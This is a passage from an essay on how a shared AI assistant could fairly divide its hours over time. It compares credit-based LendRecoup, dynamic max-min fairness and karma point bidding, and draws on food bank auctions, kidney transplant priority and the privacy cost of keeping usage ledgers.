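1. Everyone starts with no credit. A person gains one credit for each unit that others borrow from her share, and loses one for each unit she borrows.
2. In a shortage, each person has first call on her own share plus her credit, or minus her debt.
3. If anything is left, it goes first to those who have received least so far relative to their shares.

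After two days, the third person has 2 credits and the others owe 1 each. On the third day she therefore has first call on all 3 units and gets them, so everyone finishes with a total of 3.

LendRecoup guarantees that someone who reports honestly never does worse than if she had kept her own share and stayed out of the pool. Static max-min fairness guarantees this too. The obvious alternative, *dynamic max-min fairness*, does not, because it evens out everyone's totals so far, which can hurt a person who never borrowed anything. Suppose two people own 1 unit a day each. On the first day A wants 1 unit and B wants none. On the second day A wants 1 and B wants 2. Dynamic max-min fairness gives A only half a unit on the second day, so both finish with 1.5, though A would have had 2 alone. Under LendRecoup A gets 2, because nobody used B's spare unit on the first day and so it earned her no credit.

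Keeping accounts once again gives people a reason to misreport their needs. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule that treats people the same regardless of their names can be strategyproof, respect credits in this way and let nothing useful go to waste. In their proof's example, a woman needs 1 unit on the first day. If she says so, she gets 4 units over five days. If she claims to need nothing, she loses that unit but builds up credit, which brings her an extra half unit on the second day and an extra whole unit on the fifth.

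So people may be tempted to hide a present need to gain priority later. This is harder to spot than exaggeration, since few carers suspect a person who asks for nothing. It also requires some foresight. Under LendRecoup, nobody can get more today by misreporting today's need, so hiding it is a gamble for anyone who doesn't know when the next shortage will come.

Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 users over 500 rounds and repeated the simulation 50 times. They took the users' demands from the records of a Google computing cluster and set each user's share equal to their average demand.

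| Rule | Users who did worse than alone | Worst-off user as a fraction of the median, by amount received per unit of share | The same, by amount received compared with going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendRecoup | 0% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Static max-min | 0% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Dynamic max-min | 35.8% | 0.42 | 0.84 |

All three rules delivered the same total benefit, so they differed only in who got it. Dynamic max-min fairness was the most equal on the first comparison, but it left over a third of users worse off than if they had stayed out. Their losses were small; the worst-hit user lost about 4 percent on average. LendRecoup avoided those losses and was much more equal than the static rule on the first comparison. The three rules hardly differed on the second comparison. The simulation used streams of recorded jobs as its users, so it can't show how often people would hide their needs to build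 up credit.

### Priority points

LendRecoup counts every hour the same, however badly the borrower wanted it. *Karma* schemes try to take urgency into account. Everyone gets a budget of points that they can't buy or sell, and bids some of them when they want priority. The winners give up points, which the scheme shares out among everyone. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a fast lane on a motorway. A driver who bids high for a trip to the shops has fewer points left for the morning of a job interview, so drivers are competing partly with "their future selves".

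In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tried this with 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 points and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired people at random and told each of them privately how much winning would be worth. In some groups, it was usually worth 1 and occasionally 9, while in others it was equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. The person who bid more points won and gave up those points.

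In 19 of the 20 groups, people gained more in total than they could have expected from tossing a coin each round, by up to 17 percent. When the researchers ranked people by how well they did, every tenth except the bottom one did better than the corresponding tenth under random allocation. The bottom tenth did worse, and consisted largely of people who had stopped taking part, for whom the computer bid nothing. The most common mistake among the rest was to bid too much when little was at stake. A simpler version, in which people could bid either nothing or half their points, worked about as well.

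These results are encouraging for untrained users, but the game made things easy. People knew exactly how urgent each round was and could lose a few dollars at most. The fate of the people who dropped out is also a warning, because an assistant that used karma would give nothing to someone too ill or too discouraged to bid. It would need to bid on their behalf or keep some help outside the scheme.

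American food banks have used a similar scheme since 2005. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, used to offer each load to whichever one its formula ranked neediest. It didn't know what they already had, and offered potatoes to Idaho when the food bank there had a warehouse full of them. Now the food banks bid for loads with a made-up currency called shares. Prendergast (2015), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, an economist who helped design the system, describes several features that protect the weaker bidders:

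- Food banks in poorer areas get bigger budgets, and also a bigger part of the shares that the system hands back each night.
- The neediest can borrow shares without interest, and repay them out of at least half of their later income.
- A food bank with few staff can ask Feeding America to bid for it.
- A committee of food bank directors can raise a budget by up to 50 percent for hardship that the formula misses, such as a factory closure.

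The system's food supply grew from about 250 million to 350 million pounds a year, though Prendergast says it is hard to tell how much of that growth the new system caused. Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?* quotes his estimate that the market feeds an extra 60,000 people a day.

AI agents could run such schemes for individuals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday booking. The assistant that gives way receives some agent currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. Software would probably make fewer careless bids than the people in the experiment. But the paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so people with weaker ones could run out of points faster. It also discusses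 letting people exchange agent currency for ordinary money, which would bring back the advantage of wealth that karma is meant to remove.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an assistant has 12 hours a day to divide among Ana and three other people, each entitled to 3 hours. Ana has a lifelong illness and needs 6 hours every day. On Monday the others want only 2 hours each, so she gets her 6 and owes 3. On Tuesday all four want 6 hours. Under LendRecoup, Ana's whole share goes to repaying her debt, so the others get 4 hours each and she gets nothing. Everyone has received 6 hours over the two days, but this equal split takes no account of Ana's illness.

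Karma doesn't solve this either. It reflects how urgent something is for a person compared with what is usual for that person, and someone whose every day is bad has no quiet days on which to save. In theory, karma tends to maximise the product of people's long-run benefits, and doubling the importance of everything that happens to Ana doesn't change which division has the largest product. The scheme therefore can't account for her ordinary day being worse than Dev's emergency.

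The best answer seems to be the food banks' approach of giving bigger budgets to people with greater need, but somebody has to check the need first. In their simulation, Zahedi and Freeman set each user's share to that user's average demand. This is reasonable for companies that pay for what they use, but an assistant that did the same would give the biggest budget to Dev.

Zahedi and Freeman assume a fixed set of people, so their results don't cover newcomers. A newcomer who joined LendRecoup with a zero balance would have priority for an ordinary share ahead of people in debt but behind people in credit, which seems fair. Under dynamic max-min fairness, he would come first until his total matched everyone else's. If they had each received 30 hours, he could take all 12 hours a day for two and a half days. In a karma scheme, he couldn't bid if he started with no karma, so he should get a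 normal opening budget.

Each of these starting points gives some people a reason to leave and rejoin. Under LendRecoup and karma, a person in debt or out of points could start again with a clean record. Under dynamic max-min fairness, everyone except the newest member could gain by rejoining. Limiting each person to one verified account matters even more here than for one-off rules.

**Saving for a real emergency.** Accounts handle this case best. A woman who rarely asks for help builds up a balance, and when her father has a stroke she can outbid people with routine requests. But savings help only if others don't have the same emergency. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank that wanted baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. It won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula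 went to a New York food bank for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had in its whole account, even though Missouri's babies may have needed it just as much.

A large balance can also harm others. In Zahedi and Freeman's example, the woman who waited gets everything on the third day, even if one of the others is in trouble. Limits on saving, like the experiment's 18-point limit, reduce this danger but also make a careful person's savings less useful.

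**Need that comes from neglect.** Suppose Dev ignores his tax return for eleven months and asks for 12 hours of help on the last night. With accounts, the hours come out of his own budget and he has lower priority afterwards. This gives him a mild reason to start earlier next year, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether he was lazy, depressed or looking after a sick child. Avoiding that judgment is an advantage, because the models in FairFund-Bench gave much less money to people whose troubles carried a stigma.

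But a record that ignores why people needed help also counts Ana's illness against her. If the assistant excuses her and not Dev, it has to judge responsibility after all. It could limit those judgements to lasting conditions, which it would check once when setting a person's budget, and count all other help against whoever receives it. Some people whose bad luck looked like neglect would be placed lower in the queue next month, but they would not be refused help tonight.

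### Whether past help should count against someone in danger

The question is more pressing when the person will suffer serious harm without help. Transplant doctors face it when a patient's first kidney transplant fails and the patient needs another. One argument for putting such patients behind first-time candidates is that nobody should get a second kidney before others have had their first. If people should have equal chances over a lifetime, a patient who has already received a kidney has a weaker claim to another.

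The evidence on survival counts against the argument that second transplants do less good. In *Should First and Second Transplant Candidates Be Treated Equally?*, Clark, Kadatz and colleagues found that, compared with dialysis, a transplant lowered the risk of death by about 68 percent for patients whose earlier transplant had failed and 60 percent for new patients. The second-time patients did need more treatment for kidney failure afterwards, an average of 9.4 months within ten years compared with 2.4 for new patients. Clark and colleagues conclude that both groups should have equal access to organs.

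Their figures rebut the argument about benefit but not the one about fairness. The best reply to the fairness argument is that a patient's share should be measured by how much the first transplant helped, not by the fact that the hospital provided one. A patient whose first kidney failed after a month got almost nothing from it. Even a patient who had ten good years from the first kidney would lose as much by dying now as a first-time candidate in the same condition. The earlier transplant seems a reasonable tiebreaker between two otherwise similar patients, though some would prefer a lottery. It seems a poor reason to choose the patient in less danger.

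In everyday cases, the assistant can usually help the person with the more urgent need first and the other person later. Even if Ana has had 40 hours of help this month and Ben has had none, the assistant should help Ana tonight if her appeal is due at midnight and his exam is a month away. Ben can come first tomorrow. If both had appeals due at midnight and as much to lose, and the assistant could help only one, Ana's 40 hours would be a fair reason to help Ben.

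This suggests that the assistant should not count help given in grave danger against anyone's share. If it counted tonight's hours against Ana's share, she might hesitate to ask next time, and a person who had used up their share might not ask at all. The assistant would have to check claims of an emergency, as it would for the reserved hours in a one-off division.

### What the assistant would have to remember

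These accounts require little information. For LendRecoup, the assistant has to know each person's share, the hours they have received, and their balance of hours lent and borrowed. For karma, it needs only each person's balance of points. It doesn't have to record why anyone wanted help, because people reveal urgency through their bids. However, the many copies of an assistant would have to share one ledger, or a person could borrow from each copy in turn.

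Even a list of hours can be revealing. If a man's use triples in March and his balance stays near zero until autumn, anyone who sees the record can guess that something went wrong. An employer that runs the assistant could learn this about its staff without reading their messages. The assistant could reduce the risk by storing only current totals, but then nobody could check a disputed deduction.

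Most of the loss of privacy comes from making the accounts fairer. A bigger budget for Ana requires some record of her illness. Counting help against people's shares when they needed it because of neglect, but not because of bad luck, requires the assistant to know how they live. Counting what people gained from past help, not just the hours they received, requires following up on how their problems turned out. The committee that helps food banks with unusual hardship examines organisations, which have much less to keep private than a person with an addiction or a violent partner.

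How long the assistant needs to keep records also depends on the kind of fairness it aims for. To divide each day's hours equally, it can delete everything at midnight. To even out busy and quiet periods, it might need a few months of records. Equality over complete lives would require keeping a file on each person for life, which seems far too much for sharing out homework help and tax advice. Letting credits and debts expire after a year would be a reasonable compromise, although a woman who asked for nothing for three years would lose most of the credit she had saved.

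Expiry also avoids some of the problems with deletion. People often want a company to erase what it knows about them, and a person in debt would have an extra reason to ask. If the assistant erased his debt too, the people who had lent him their hours would never get them back, but to keep the debt it would have to keep enough information to recognise him when he returned.
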